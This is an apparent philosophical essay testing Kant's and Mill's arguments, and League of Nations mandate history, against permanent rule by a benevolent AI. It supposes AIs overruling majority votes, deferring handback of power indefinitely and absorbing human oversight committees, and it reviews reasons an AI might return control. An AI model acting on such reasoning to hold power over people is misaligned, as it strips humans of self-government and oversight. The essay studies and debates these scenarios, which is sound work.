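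Kant argued that human beings have a vocation to make progress, which means extending their knowledge and correcting their errors. A permanent creed would make this impossible for the next age. The generation that swore to it would commit "a crime against human nature", and its descendants would be entitled to reject it.

Kant then tested any law by asking whether a people could impose it on itself. A people could accept a fixed creed for a short, definite time, to establish some order while it waited for something better. Everyone would have to remain free to publish criticisms, and the arrangement would last only until public understanding had improved enough for people to propose a replacement to the crown. But a people could not accept a creed closed to public doubt, even for one lifetime. A man may postpone his own enlightenment for a while, but he may not renounce it for himself, and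 still less for his descendants. A monarch may not renounce it for his people either, because his lawmaking authority rests on uniting their will in his own.

If 99 per cent of voters approved permanent AI rule in a referendum, Kant's argument implies that their grandchildren would not be bound by it, however fair the vote was. A ten-year handoff with open criticism and a definite end might be acceptable. Similar reasoning applies to the question, raised on Forethought's podcast, of whether humanity should tie itself to the mast. Ulysses bound only himself, and only until the ship was past the Sirens, whereas permanent AI rule would also bind later generations.

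The argument has a gap, though. Kant was objecting to a creed that nobody may publicly question, and a benevolent AI ruler might let people question everything. Its own opinions would also improve, since Adelstein wants AIs that keep revising their values. Permanent AI rule would fix who decides without necessarily fixing what anyone believes. For Kant's argument to count against it, we have to add that progress includes changing one's institutions as well as one's opinions. Kant comes close to this when he requires that better public understanding lead to a new arrangement, but in the essay the people can only take their proposal to the crown, and he doesn't explain what happens if the crown refuses.

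Kant also argued, in 1793, that nobody can sign a contract that leaves him with duties and no rights, because it would take away his right to make contracts and so cancel itself. This argument would rule out a people surrendering everything to an AI. It is less clear that it would rule out surrendering only the power to make laws while keeping all their private rights.

### Paternal government

That later argument comes from Kant's 1793 essay *Theory and Practice*, which also contains his best-known attack on benevolent rule. He argues that laws exist to limit each person's freedom so that it can coexist with everyone else's. They can't be based on happiness, because people disagree about what happiness is and keep changing their minds. Each person may therefore seek happiness in their own way, as long as they leave others the same freedom, and nobody may impose their own idea of happiness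 on someone else.

A paternal government breaks this rule. Its subjects have to wait for the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy, and then hope he is kind enough to want them to be happy. This is why Kant called such a government "the greatest conceivable despotism".

Kant was comparing constitutions, not how pleasant life is under them, so his claim can stand even if most people would rather live under a kind father than under Nero. He objected that a paternal constitution suspends its subjects' whole freedom and leaves them no rights, so that everything they have depends on the ruler's kindness. According to the Kant Lexicon's *Despotism*, he called three things despotism: paternalism, law and force without freedom, and a government in which the same person makes the laws and carries them out.

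A benevolent AI ruler would escape part of this charge, because it leaves private life largely free. It could go further and pass only laws that stop people from harming each other. Kant allowed rulers to promote prosperity, for example by restricting imports, as long as their aim was to keep the state strong and not to make people happy against their will.

In the flooded city, the AI treats people as children if it moves them because they would be safer inland, but it isn't being paternal in Kant's sense if it moves them because their failed sea wall would flood the next town. A supporter could design an AI ruler that gave only reasons of the second kind, and the objection to paternal government would not apply to it. That ruler would hardly be a guardian, however, since a guardian decides for the ward's own good.

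### Arguing and obeying

The main objection to using Kant against AI rule is that he lived under an absolute monarch, Frederick II of Prussia, and praised him. In "What Is Enlightenment?", Kant called his time "the century of Frederick" and credited the king with leaving people free in matters of conscience and letting them publish criticisms even of his laws. Only such a ruler, he wrote, can say: "Argue as much as you will and about what you will; only obey!"

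An AI could meet this standard better than Frederick did. It could protect every critic and read every pamphlet, and it would have no reason to fear any of them. If enlightenment requires only free public argument, people could be fully enlightened without ever making a law.

Kant thought a king with a disciplined army was better for free thought than a republic. As Taylor reconstructs his reasoning, a half-enlightened electorate would censor ideas that upset it and respond weakly to disorder, while such a king can safely let people write what they like. By the same reasoning, a benevolent AI ruler that nobody could overthrow would be able to allow this even more safely. Hamann thought Kant's arrangement was a bad bargain. Freyenhagen explains that Hamann compared criticism under it to a mere dessert that people get after they have obeyed.

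The end of the essay suggests one reply. Kant compares free thinking to a seed that grows under a hard shell. As free thinking grows, people become more capable of acting freely, and eventually the principles of government change too. Taylor takes this to mean that enlightened absolutism is supposed to end itself, because the free discussion that the king protects prepares people to govern.

Tutelage may not end under an AI. On Taylor's reading, kings give up power because they compete with other states and need educated subjects and money for their wars. In return, they gradually let assemblies vote on taxes. Each step helps the king in the short run, although he loses his power in the end. A superintelligent ruler could presumably defend and finance itself without the public's help, so its only reason to give up power would be a duty to do so.

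Kant's later work does give rulers that duty, which comes from his theory of self-legislation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy*, his politics is based on the value of a rational being's capacity to govern itself morally and to set its own ends. In 1793 Kant applied this to law, arguing that people can't do themselves an injustice but can suffer one when someone else decides for them. He concluded that a law that binds everybody must come from the will of the whole people, and that no individual, however wise, can make law for a commonwealth.

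The same essay weakens this argument against AI rule. Kant says the people need not actually agree to a law for it to be just. It is enough that a whole people could possibly agree to it, even if they would refuse it today. A superintelligent AI could apply that test better than any parliament, so supporters of AI rule might claim that Kant's theory favours them. Kant also forbids all rebellion, even against a tyrant who has broken the original contract, because nobody would have the authority to judge between the people and the head of state.

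Kant's *Doctrine of Right* (1797) is harder for them to use. As Taylor shows, Kant holds that legislative authority can belong only to the united will of the people, who act through deputies. The deputies decide on taxes and wars, and may depose the ruler but not punish him. Kant also requires rulers to gradually turn their government into a republic of this kind. Absolute rule is then acceptable only as a stage towards self-government, and an AI that intended to rule forever would be refusing to do what Kant required of every monarch.

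Taylor reports a different reading by Cronin and Kersting, who think Kant required only that different people make the laws and carry them out, which an AI government might arrange. They rely on a passage in "Perpetual Peace" (1795) where Kant seems not to care much who holds supreme power. Taylor answers that the passage is about the executive, not the legislature. The 1797 text seems to support him, since Kant states there that a true republic can only be a system in which the citizens act through their deputies.

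If Taylor is right, free argument isn't enough. People who may criticise every law but can't change any still live under someone else's will, even if the laws are excellent. Kant defended free speech partly because rulers make mistakes, and he remarked that a head of state who never erred would have to be more than human. A superintelligent AI might come close to never erring, which would weaken that part of his defence. The argument from self-legislation would still apply, because it doesn't depend on the ruler making mistakes.

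Supporters of AI rule can reject Kant's premise that it is unjust to make people's decisions for them even when they end up better off. Those who judge governments by their results will ask why this is unjust. Kant thought this view confuses happiness with right, and he had no argument from results to offer them.

### The people Kant himself left as wards

In *Theory and Practice*, Kant limits voting on laws to adult men who are their own masters and have some property, which can include a trade or skill. A voter may earn his living by selling what he makes, but not by letting others make use of him. This rule admits a wig-maker but excludes a barber. Kant also denies citizenship to servants, shop assistants and labourers, though they must obey the laws and enjoy their protection. He admits that it is somewhat difficult to say who counts as his own master.

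A labourer could hope to earn his independence, but a woman could not. Even a rich widow who depended on nobody had no vote, and Taylor can explain this only as a prejudice with no basis in Kant's philosophy. Schulting is more generous, citing a lecture in which Kant says that children *cannot* use their own understanding, while women *are not allowed* to. He infers that Kant thought society had made women immature. That may be so, but Schulting concedes that Kant should then have concluded that women can and must become independent. Freyenhagen is the harshest of the three, arguing that Kant writes as one of the few who are already enlightened, and so sets himself up as a new guardian over women and the "great masses".

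Kant's ideal state therefore contained many lifelong wards. A supporter of AI rule could point out that he apparently saw no injustice in this, and ask why it would be unjust to put everyone else in the same position.

Taylor suggests that Kant excluded labourers from voting because he worried that people who depend on someone else for food and protection would vote as that person wished, which would give him extra votes. This is a reason for making the labourer independent rather than keeping him dependent. The same worry applies to AI, because if an AI system came to feed, house and employ everyone, nobody would be their own master, and by Kant's standard nobody would be qualified to vote.

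## Mill on how governing develops the governed

John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), offered the kind of argument from results that Kant lacked. Mill was a utilitarian, who judged actions and institutions by how much happiness they produce. He thought the most important thing a government produces is the character of the people who live under it. He used the word "faculties" for people's capacities to judge, plan, deliberate, cooperate and take responsibility. His developmental argument for self-government is that these faculties grow only with use, and that taking part in government uses them in a way that little else in ordinary life does.

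### Two tests of a government

Mill judged governments by how well they manage public business, given the abilities their people already have, and by how far they improve those people in intelligence, virtue and practical energy.

Mill ranked improving the governed first, partly because good management depends on it. Careful rules of evidence achieve nothing if witnesses lie and judges take bribes, and a wide franchise achieves little if voters choose whichever candidate spends the most money. But this reason is much weaker under a benevolent AI ruler, which takes no bribes and needs no voters. Supporters of such a ruler can agree with Mill about corrupt judges and still conclude that, under AI rule, the courts no longer depend on human virtue.

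The remaining benefit of improvement is to the people who improve. Cerovac (2021) explains in *J. S. Mill and the Epistemic Justification of Democracy* that Mill thought pleasures that use our higher faculties are better than others, so developed people can enjoy a better kind of happiness. Scholars disagree about whether he also valued using those faculties for its own sake. If he did, people with stunted faculties would have lost something however much they enjoyed themselves. If he valued only the pleasures, an AI could in principle make up for the stunted faculties by finding people equally good pleasures elsewhere.

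Mill also conceded that a government can hardly do more to improve people than do its ordinary work well, because just laws and honest courts help a people to advance. This helps supporters of AI rule, since an AI that cured childhood diseases and ran excellent schools would make people more capable even if they never voted. Mill therefore has to show that taking part in government teaches people something that good government alone doesn't.

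### The good-despot argument

In the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill attacks an old saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He grants for the sake of argument that the despot makes good laws, appoints the best officials and taxes people lightly. He points out that this is a lot to grant, because the despot would have to know what every branch of the administration was doing in every district, with no more hours in his day than a labourer has.

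An AI could avoid this difficulty by attending to thousands of matters at once. But Mill says that his argument can do without it, and he goes on to imagine a ruler of "superhuman mental activity" who has overcome it. The rest of his argument therefore applies to a benevolent AI ruler almost as it stands:

1. However well an absolute ruler governs, the people have no say in their collective fate.
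2. Hardly anyone takes the trouble to think hard about a subject when their thinking will have no practical effect.
3. People without a say will therefore mostly stop thinking seriously about public affairs.
4. Faculties grow only with use, and most people use them fully only for practical ends.
5. Sympathy also depends on action, so people who have nothing to do for their country stop caring about it.
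6. Most people's intelligence and sympathies will therefore shrink under even the best absolute ruler.
7. Improving the people is a government's most important task, so this ruler fails at what matters most.

Mill expected such a people to retain some intelligence. Families would still run their own affairs, a few scholars would pursue science, and officials would learn how to administer things. But most people would know politics only as an amateur knows a craft whose tools he has never used. They would attend to material comfort and, once they had it, to private amusements. Mill granted that private business develops some intelligence, but only within a narrow range of ideas, and his argument depends heavily on whether that range is as narrow as he thought.

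Mill also warned from history that a passive nation declines, and that a stronger despot or a fiercer people may conquer it. He added that the mild rule of Augustus prepared the Romans to put up with Tiberius, so he thought a good despotism does more harm to an advanced country than a bad one. Neither warning applies to a benevolent AI ruler, which can defend its people and will never be replaced by a wicked successor. Supporters of AI rule still have to answer the numbered premises, because none of them depends on conquest or succession.

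### Active and passive characters

Later in the chapter, Mill contrasts active people, who struggle against evils and try to change their circumstances, with passive people, who endure evils and adapt. He argues that all improvement in human affairs comes from discontented people, even though moralists usually praise the passive type and most people prefer contented neighbours, who don't compete with them. He also thinks that active people learn patience more easily than passive people become energetic. People who constantly test their strength against difficulties find out which ones they can't overcome and stop brooding about them.

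Mill thinks passive people are often discontented. They want what others have, do nothing to get it, and resent those who succeed. His evidence is poor, mostly sweeping and prejudiced claims that Asians and southern Europeans are especially envious.

Mill's account of how absolute power produces passivity is much better. Most despots want their subjects to keep quiet, but Mill argued that a despot's position represses people even if he doesn't want it to. People give up more readily when they are certain they will fail than when someone merely discourages them. This applies fully to a benevolent AI ruler, even one that welcomes protests.

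Mill thought that good despots often interfere more than bad ones. A bad despot may leave people alone once he has what he wants, whereas a good one insists on showing them how to do their own business better. Mill's example is Colbert, the minister of Louis XIV who made French manufacturers follow fixed processes. A benevolent AI ruler avoids Colbert's mistake because it lets a baker bake as he likes.

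### Juries, parish offices and work that officials would do better

Mill thought that ordinary people become active citizens by taking turns at public work. He observed that most jobs are routine and done to meet daily wants, so they never lead people to think beyond themselves and their families. A shopkeeper who serves on a jury or holds a parish office has to weigh interests that aren't his own and decide by principles that exist for the common good. He usually works beside people more used to thinking this way, who explain their reasons to him. Mill called this a school of public spirit, and thought that a man who never takes part in such work has no common undertaking with his neighbour and so sees him only as a competitor.

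Mill's most ambitious example was ancient Athens, where ordinary citizens judged cases in the popular courts and voted in the assembly. He believed this had raised the average Athenian above any other mass of people in history, and he cited the quality of the speeches that orators thought would persuade them. But a few great speeches are only weak evidence about the average listener. Researchers have since looked for better evidence on whether participation develops people.

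Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) addresses the objection that amateurs do public work badly. In the last chapter, he argues that citizens should often do a thing themselves, even when officials would on average do it better, because doing it educates them. His examples are juries, town government, and charities and businesses run by voluntary associations. He calls these "questions of development" rather than questions of liberty.

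In Adelstein's comparison with an amateur who can veto Magnus Carlsen's moves, the amateur should never use the veto if the only aim is to win. But if Mill is right that governing develops people, the amateur's learning matters too, and nobody learns chess without choosing moves, including bad ones.

Unlike a beginner who loses at chess, however, a badly run town can hurt its neighbours. Mill saw this difficulty, and he defended the unusual powers of the Poor Law Board, a central body that supervised poor relief in England, because a badly run district could create paupers for the whole country to support. But he didn't say how much worse results could get before they outweighed the improvement in citizens. Suppose the people of a city grow wiser by running their own hospitals, but fifty more patients die each year than would die under an AI. *On Liberty* doesn't tell us whether the gain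 in wisdom justifies the deaths. Letting people do the work also becomes harder to justify as AI improves, because their results fall further short of the AI's. This is a serious problem for the developmental argument, and Mill didn't have to face it because his officials were only somewhat better than his citizens.

Mill's practical rule was to spread power as widely as efficiency allows while collecting information at the centre and sending it out from there. The central body should know what every locality is doing and share the lessons with all of them. Its advice would carry great authority, but it could compel local officers only to obey laws passed by the legislature. An advisory AI would fit this description well. Mill thought the harm begins when the centre does people's work for them instead of helping them do it.

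Mill also thought this harm increases with the government's competence. If the state employs all the ablest people, nobody outside it has the experience to judge what it does, and without capable critics the officials themselves sink into routine. By assumption, a benevolent AI ruler wouldn't decline in this way, but people with no experience of public business would have to take its continued excellence on trust.

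### A despot who lets people argue

The natural way to soften AI rule is to have the AI consult people. Mill considered a human despot who does this by allowing a free press, letting towns run their own affairs and perhaps listening to elected councils, while keeping the power to tax and the final say over laws. Mill conceded that this arrangement would remove a considerable part of the evils of despotism. People could become politically active again, and their opinions would not merely echo the government's.

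Eventually, though, most of the despot's subjects will oppose something he wants. If he gives way, he becomes a constitutional king, who differs from the people's other servants only in that they can't remove him. If he refuses, he must either suppress the opposition or live in permanent conflict with it. Mill thought this conflict could end only with the despot submitting or losing his throne.

Suppose 70 per cent of the people in the flooded city vote for a sea wall and the AI thinks they should move inland. If it builds the wall and always gives way in such cases, the people govern themselves and the AI works for them. If it moves them anyway, it is a despot in Mill's sense, but the conflict won't end as he predicted because nobody can depose it. The majority would more likely stop trying, as Mill thought people do when they are certain to fail.

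The AI might avoid the dilemma by persuading people before they vote. This would be fine in a single case if its arguments were honest, but if it won every argument, public opinion would only repeat the government's views. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains why people might stop resisting. Citizens normally give experts authority conditionally, as rough equals who can withdraw it. If everyone considered the AI's judgement superintelligent, nobody would seem qualified to resist it, and deference would become blind. The paper therefore supports using AI to help a public work out what it thinks, but argues that treating the AI's conclusions as binding would be profoundly disempowering.

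The AI could also let most votes stand. If it put a hundred decisions a year to the vote and overruled only the three most dangerous results, people would have good reason to think about all hundred. Learner drivers learn to drive beside an instructor who has a second brake. This form of AI rule probably withstands the developmental argument best, and Mill's concession supports it. He still objected that citizens would hold their liberty "on sufferance", like the slaves of an indulgent master, because the ruler could take it back whenever he chose. That objection concerns citizens' standing rather than their development, so it would apply even if their faculties flourished.

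Mill doubted that a despot could keep both his power and an educated people. He argued that any education that makes people more than machines eventually leads them to claim control of their own actions, and gave the example of the eighteenth-century French philosophers, who had been taught by Jesuits. If he was right, an AI that educated people well and never gave up power would frustrate a desire it had created. But his prediction is less certain than he made it sound, since plenty of people learn a lot about medicine without wanting to treat themselves.

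### Tocqueville's mild guardian

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French writer who had travelled in the United States, described a government that weakens people by looking after them about twenty years before Mill raised the same worry. In *M. de Tocqueville on Democracy in America*, Mill credited him with the first analytical inquiry into the influence of democracy.

In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville predicted that democratic nations would have guardians rather than tyrants. He imagined a crowd of equal people, each absorbed in family and friends and a stranger to everyone else. They live under "an immense and tutelary power" that provides for their security and arranges their pleasures. It would resemble a parent if it prepared them for adulthood, but it tries to keep them in "perpetual childhood". It covers society with small, complicated rules that even energetic people can't get through.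 It seldom forces anyone to act, but it eventually reduces the nation to a flock of timid, hard-working animals with the government as its shepherd.

*On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (2019) raises a modern version of this fear. It suggests that the next dictator may be an efficient autonomous system rather than an unpleasant ruler. Such a system would use information from citizens to prescribe whatever behaviour best serves its goal.

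A benevolent AI ruler, however, differs from Tocqueville's guardian in that it leaves private life largely free and takes over great matters. Tocqueville thought that petty rules do most of the damage, because people meet them every day and slowly lose the habit of using their own will, whereas they have to obey on great matters only occasionally. He was inclined to think freedom less necessary in great matters than in small ones, if people could be sure of having one without the other. A benevolent AI ruler therefore lacks much of what he feared most, and anyone who quotes him against it should admit this.

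Mill would hardly have welcomed rule by a benevolent AI. It would decide even the small public matters, such as tram routes, that he wanted citizens to manage together. He also thought this kind of despotism would be at its worst under a ruler who answered to nobody.

### Does absolute power make people passive?

Mill wrote that the very idea of absolute power implies a passive people. By definition, people under an absolute ruler don't make the decisions, but their minds need not be idle. Kant, for example, was a subject of Frederick the Great. Mill's own first chapter also contains a counterexample. He says that in the age of Frederick and Catherine the Great, almost every throne in Europe had a reforming monarch, and new ideas filled all the active minds among the French nobility.

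Mill could answer that these people were exceptional, and that he had allowed for a few in every generation who enjoy thinking for its own sake. The people in the example also had some hope of changing things, since reforming kings took advice and a revolution could remove a king who didn't. So premise 2 may hold despite the example, but it follows that passivity depends on whether people expect their thinking to matter, and only indirectly on who holds power.

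That creates a difficulty for democracy. One vote among ten million almost never decides an election, so a voter who thinks hard only when her thinking will have an effect has little more reason to do so than a king's subject. She might even have more influence over a ruling AI than over an election. Mill assumed that a despot would hear suggestions only from people of established reputation, but an AI could read everyone's suggestions and change its plan because of one good argument.

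A superintelligence would already have thought of nearly every argument its subjects could give it. Most of what they could tell it would be about themselves, such as how much they would miss their street if they had to move inland. Reporting this takes little judgement and would leave them in nearly the same position as Hinton's baby.

Tocqueville thought that occasional voting does little to develop people's faculties. In the democracy he feared, citizens console themselves for being in tutelage by remembering that they chose their guardians. They leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master, then return to it. He predicted that voting occasionally would not stop them from losing the ability to think and act for themselves, and that they would soon choose badly as well. Someone who votes in a national election every four years between the ages of 18 and 80 votes about 15 times.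 If she spends ten hours on each election, that comes to 150 hours over her lifetime, or about a month of full-time work, which seems unlikely to do much to form her character.

Mill's argument is much stronger for juries and local committees than for voting in elections, because a juror is one of twelve and her judgement can change the verdict. Cerovac reads Mill as thinking that merely voting for representatives would not improve people enough. On his reading, much of the education comes from debate in parliament, parties, public meetings and the press, and participation has to be part of daily life. Mill admitted that politics fills only a small place in modern life, which is one reason he also wanted workers to own their firms and elect the managers. Even this may be too hopeful if the economist Joseph Schumpeter and the philosopher Jason Brennan, whom Cerovac cites, are right that taking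 part in democratic politics tends to make people worse.

If juries and committees do most of the educating, a benevolent AI ruler could keep them and abolish only parliaments. But Mill argued that people get the full benefit of freedom only if they are citizens with the same privileges as anyone else, or expect to become so. He thought people are discouraged when they can only plead with those who decide their fate. This is plausible, but he didn't estimate how much of the benefit people would lose, and a supporter of AI rule could accept a modest loss in return for much better laws.

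*Rules Before Oracles* (2026) proposes the opposite division of labour, in which AI takes over productive work so that people have time to govern themselves. It describes representative democracy, uncharitably, as a way for people with jobs to save time by electing somebody to be a citizen for them, which leaves their own participation thin and performative. Under the paper's proposal, an AI could run the bakery while the baker sat on the flood committee. A benevolent AI ruler would instead take over the committee's decisions and leave him to run the bakery.

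### The government of leading-strings

Mill accepted benevolent absolute rule over some peoples. He thought the right government for a people is the one that helps it take its next step forward without making it unfit for the step after that. He argued that a people that had learned only to obey direct orders needed a ruler who had enough force to compel obedience but seldom used it. This ruler would supervise everything in a general way but leave individuals to do much for themselves. Mill called this a "government of leading-strings", after the strings that once held up children learning to walk. He thought the Incas in Peru and the Jesuits in Paraguay had governed this way.

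Mill's ranking of peoples from savage to civilised was crude and prejudiced, and he spent most of his working life at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. But the strong ruler he accepted for peoples he thought unready for self-government, one who seldom uses force and leaves people to manage their daily lives, is close to a benevolent AI ruler. Supporters of AI rule might therefore claim his exception for humanity as a whole.

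The Fraser Institute's *Mill’s Considerations on Representative Government* quotes a passage from *On Liberty* that makes it difficult to defend permanent AI tutelage on Mill's terms. Mill says there that despotism is legitimate only if it aims at people's improvement and actually achieves it, and only until they can improve through free and equal discussion. This standard, like Locke's, is a threshold. Adults already meet it, and they would still meet it if a far cleverer speaker joined the discussion.

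Supporters of tutelage can make a better case from Mill's conditions for representative government. The people must be willing to accept it, willing and able to preserve it, and able to do what it requires of them for it to achieve its purposes. They might no longer meet the last condition if superintelligence made public affairs too hard for any human.

But Mill allowed leading-strings only as a way of gradually training people to walk alone. His exception therefore covers the AI's rule only if the AI can train people to govern in the harder world, and then only temporarily. Supporters could fairly reply that he never considered people whom no training would help. Mill's nearest answer is his general principle that participation should be as great as a community's level of improvement allows. This would give people a share in whatever they could still manage, so it wouldn't support handing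 everything to the AI for ever.

Mill also warned that guardians may help a people advance and then keep it from advancing further. He claimed that the priests of ancient Egypt and the paternal emperors of China brought their nations to a certain point, where progress stopped because the people had never gained the mental liberty to go further. He contrasted them with the ancient Jews, whose prophets could denounce kings with the authority of God. He thought this kind of opposition was the only real security for continued progress. His historical evidence is very thin. An AI ruler could also protect its critics, and one that kept revising its own views might not need them to make progress. But the people under it might still stop developing, and their development was the kind of progress Mill cared about most.

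Mill accepted temporary dictatorship in emergencies, such as ancient Greek cities granted to Solon and Pittacus, but only if the dictator used all his power to remove whatever kept the nation from being free. An AI that took charge during an epidemic and then handed its powers back could meet that standard.

The Fraser Institute objects that Mill paid too little attention to how soon a people would be ready for self-rule and who would decide. It adds that foreign rulers in India stood to lose wealth and power by leaving. A benevolent AI ruler would have no such interest in staying, but people who had never been allowed to govern could not show it that they were able to.

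## Temporary tutelage and who decides when it ends

Kant and Mill both accepted rule by guardians as a stage on the way to self-government. Supporters of AI rule could likewise propose that an AI govern through the most dangerous decades and then give its authority back. Neither philosopher explained who would decide when the guardians' rule should end. In the twentieth century, several governments promised to rule other peoples only until those peoples were ready to govern themselves, so there is a record of how such promises turn out.

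### Promises to hand over power

After the First World War, the victors used Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations to place Germany's colonies and the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations", which would govern them as mandatories, or agents of the League. They argued that the inhabitants could not yet stand by themselves in "the strenuous conditions of the modern world". This is an early version of the argument that superintelligence could make public affairs too hard for people who once managed them.

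The drafters varied the mandates according to how developed they judged each people to be. People in former Ottoman provinces such as Iraq and Syria would receive advice and assistance "until such time as they are able to stand alone". In Central Africa the mandatory would run the administration itself, subject to a ban on the slave trade and other abuses. South West Africa and some Pacific islands would be governed under the mandatory's own laws, as part of its territory. Every mandatory had to send the League a yearly report, but only the clause on the Ottoman provinces included a condition for ending the mandate. South Africa, the mandatory for South West Africa, stayed until 1990, when the territory became independent as Namibia.

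Iraq's mandate ended much sooner. Britain first promised to support Iraq's entry into the League in 1932 if it made satisfactory progress. Iraqis resented the condition, and Britain dropped it in 1929. Britain then had to persuade the League's mandates commission that Iraq was ready. *The Proposed Termination of the Iraq Mandate*, a law article from the time, remarks on how unusual it was for a great power to try to convince sceptical outsiders of this, when most dependencies had needed to fight for independence. According to the minutes of the League of Nations (1931), the commission considered whether Iraq had a settled government that could keep essential services running, and whether it could maintain its territory and political independence. A press report of January 1932, *Britain's Iraq Mandate*, lists protection for minorities and guaranteed privileges for foreigners among the most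 important conditions.

Privileges for foreigners have little to do with whether Iraqis could govern themselves. Established states might also have failed the condition about territory. Germany had overrun most of Belgium in 1914, yet nobody proposed putting Belgium under a guardian, and the League later gave it a mandate in Africa. But the commission was right to worry about minorities. In August 1933, ten months after Iraq joined the League, Iraqi soldiers massacred Assyrian villagers in and around Simele.

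In the Jones Act of 1916, the United States similarly promised to recognise Philippine independence once the islands had a stable government. President Woodrow Wilson told Congress in December 1920 that Filipinos had met this condition. Congress did nothing, and the next president, Warren Harding, sent Leonard Wood and Cameron Forbes to investigate. They reported in 1921 that Filipinos needed more time to master the powers they already had. Different people were now judging a Philippine government that had hardly changed in those months.

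That argument ended only when Congress set a date. A 1934 act provided for a ten-year transition under an elected Philippine government, and independence came on schedule on 4 July 1946, despite three years of Japanese occupation. The United States left partly out of self-interest, since American farmers who competed with Philippine sugar had lobbied for independence.

After the Second World War, trusteeship replaced the mandates. Article 76 of the United Nations Charter required the guardians to promote progress towards "self-government or independence as may be appropriate" to each territory and to the wishes of its people. In Chapter XI, colonial powers also accepted a duty to develop self-government in their other colonies. Nobody set a general deadline, but by 1994 tutelage had ended in all eleven trust territories, which had either become independent or voluntarily associated themselves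 with another state.

By 1960 many countries once under tutelage had joined the UN and lost patience with the idea of readiness. Forty-three African and Asian countries, including Iraq and the Philippines, sponsored Resolution 1514, in which the UN General Assembly (1960) declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". The resolution called for immediate steps to transfer all powers to dependent peoples, according to their freely expressed will. Eighty-nine countries voted for it, none voted against, and nine abstained, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States.

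The United Nations' *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, a yearbook account of the debate, reports that Britain, Australia and New Zealand defended colonialism as a necessary transitional phase. Australia cited the tremendous physical difficulties of its work in eastern New Guinea, and Britain pointed out that 14 of its territories had fewer than 100,000 people. But the British representative also accepted that colonialism was out of date insofar as it meant the permanent subjection of one people to another.

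Supporters of AI rule could argue that the word "pretext" doesn't apply to a benevolent AI, because a pretext is a reason given in place of the real one, and the AI would delay a handover out of real worry about people's readiness. But the Assembly also asked for the transfer "without any conditions or reservations", which excludes sincere conditions too. Its position makes sense only if a people has a right to govern itself before it governs well.

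### How a guardian can put off the end

Because the guardian decides whether the ward is ready, it can put off leaving for a very long time without breaking its promise to leave. If the ward meets one standard, the guardian can set another. The guardian also controls the practice the ward needs to become ready. People learn to run a treasury by running one, so a guardian that waits for them to learn before handing over the treasury will never hand it over.

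Suppose the AI promises to return control of the coastal city's flood defences once the inhabitants can manage them. They have never managed a flood, because the AI moved them inland before the first one and dealt with the next three itself. They point out that they run their schools well, but the AI can truthfully answer that this doesn't show they can manage a flood.

### A guardian with nothing to gain

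Colonial powers drew money, soldiers and naval bases from the territories they ruled, which gave them a strong reason to judge those territories unready for self-government. A benevolent AI ruler would gain nothing by staying in power. It would not invent failings or raise the standard in bad faith, and it could probably judge people's abilities more accurately than any commission. This removes much of what made colonial promises unreliable.

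A guardian may also stay in power without any self-interest. Suppose the AI considers every January whether people would be better off if it handed over power that year. It estimates that 10,000 more people would die in the first year of human rule than under its own, so it waits. The next year's estimate is much the same, so it waits again. Each decision may be right judged by its results, but together they amount to permanent rule. Even a long apprenticeship wouldn't change the answer if people still governed worse than the AI at the end of it, because they would never make up for the lives lost while they learned. The AI would have a reason to leave only if it counted people's development, or self-government itself, as worth some loss in other results.

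The AI's evidence would also be lopsided, because everybody can see the harm if it hands over too early, as they could at Simele, but nobody finds out how well people would have coped if it stays too long. A cautious guardian will therefore tend to stay too long, however kind it is. A superintelligence might correct for this by estimating the unseen outcome accurately, but people would have to take its word for the estimate. A kind guardian also has a motive to withhold practice, because practice means letting people make mistakes it could have prevented.

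The AI's work may also make governing harder. If it spends thirty years rebuilding the power grid, the tax system and medicine in ways that only it can understand, it may unintentionally raise the ability needed to govern from 60 to 200. An AI that planned to leave would have to build simpler systems than it could, and people would have worse medicine or more expensive electricity as a result.

The comparison with empires also raises a difficulty for supporters of AI rule, because imperial guardians sometimes withdrew out of self-interest. Iraqi discontent made the mandate troublesome for Britain, and American farmers wanted less competition from Philippine sugar. A superintelligent ruler would face no such pressure. It would also lack the need for war money that, on Taylor's reading of Kant, leads kings to share power.

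If the gap between AI and humans keeps widening, a threshold rule still lets people govern once they can do the job acceptably, but more lives are lost when they take over. Suppose that human government would save 70 lives in some period and the AI would save 100. If people take over, 30 more people die. If a century later the AI would save 1,000 in the same length of time and people would still save only 70, taking over means 930 more deaths. Anyone who wants handback should therefore want it early, before the gap grows.

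Adelstein doubts that humans could keep control in the long run. He expects AIs to become so superior that selection pressures will favour people who hand critical decisions to AIs. If he is right, any period of restored human rule would be temporary. He allows that a very high level of top-down coordination might prevent this. A departing AI ruler could provide that coordination by enforcing a ban on any new handoff, but it would then still be ruling people in that one respect.

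### Why an AI might hand power back

People who expect a handoff to AIs have begun to discuss how it might be reversed, which is difficult partly because it may have no clear beginning. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes trusting AIs with enough power to take over from letting them make the decisions. Kokotajlo compares the second to a child king who relies on a Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but the vizier's views are a better guide to whether the kingdom will go to war. His example is the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional forecast in which a human committee formally oversees a group of superintelligences. The committee has stopped objecting to their plans, because whenever it objected they patiently explained why it was wrong. It is learning only to agree with them, unlike Locke's infant king, whose tutors were preparing him to rule.

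*three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, an essay that draws on Kokotajlo's distinction, suggests several reasons why AIs might return authority of their own accord:

- They might decide that the handoff was a mistake by human standards, perhaps because too few people had agreed to it or because the danger had been smaller than it seemed.
- They might finish a limited task, such as defeating a hostile AI or preventing coups.
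- They might be unable to go further without becoming more capable or entering unfamiliar conditions, and be unable to make themselves trustworthy there.
- They might discover that their own values were wrong, yet be honest enough to hand back power because of it.

A benevolent AI ruler is assumed to be reliable, so it would have no reason to step down out of doubt about its own trustworthiness. A better guardian therefore has fewer reasons to leave. The essay describes a more modest AI, one that stays near human intelligence and aims mainly to get humanity through an emergency. Completing that task would give it a good reason to stop.

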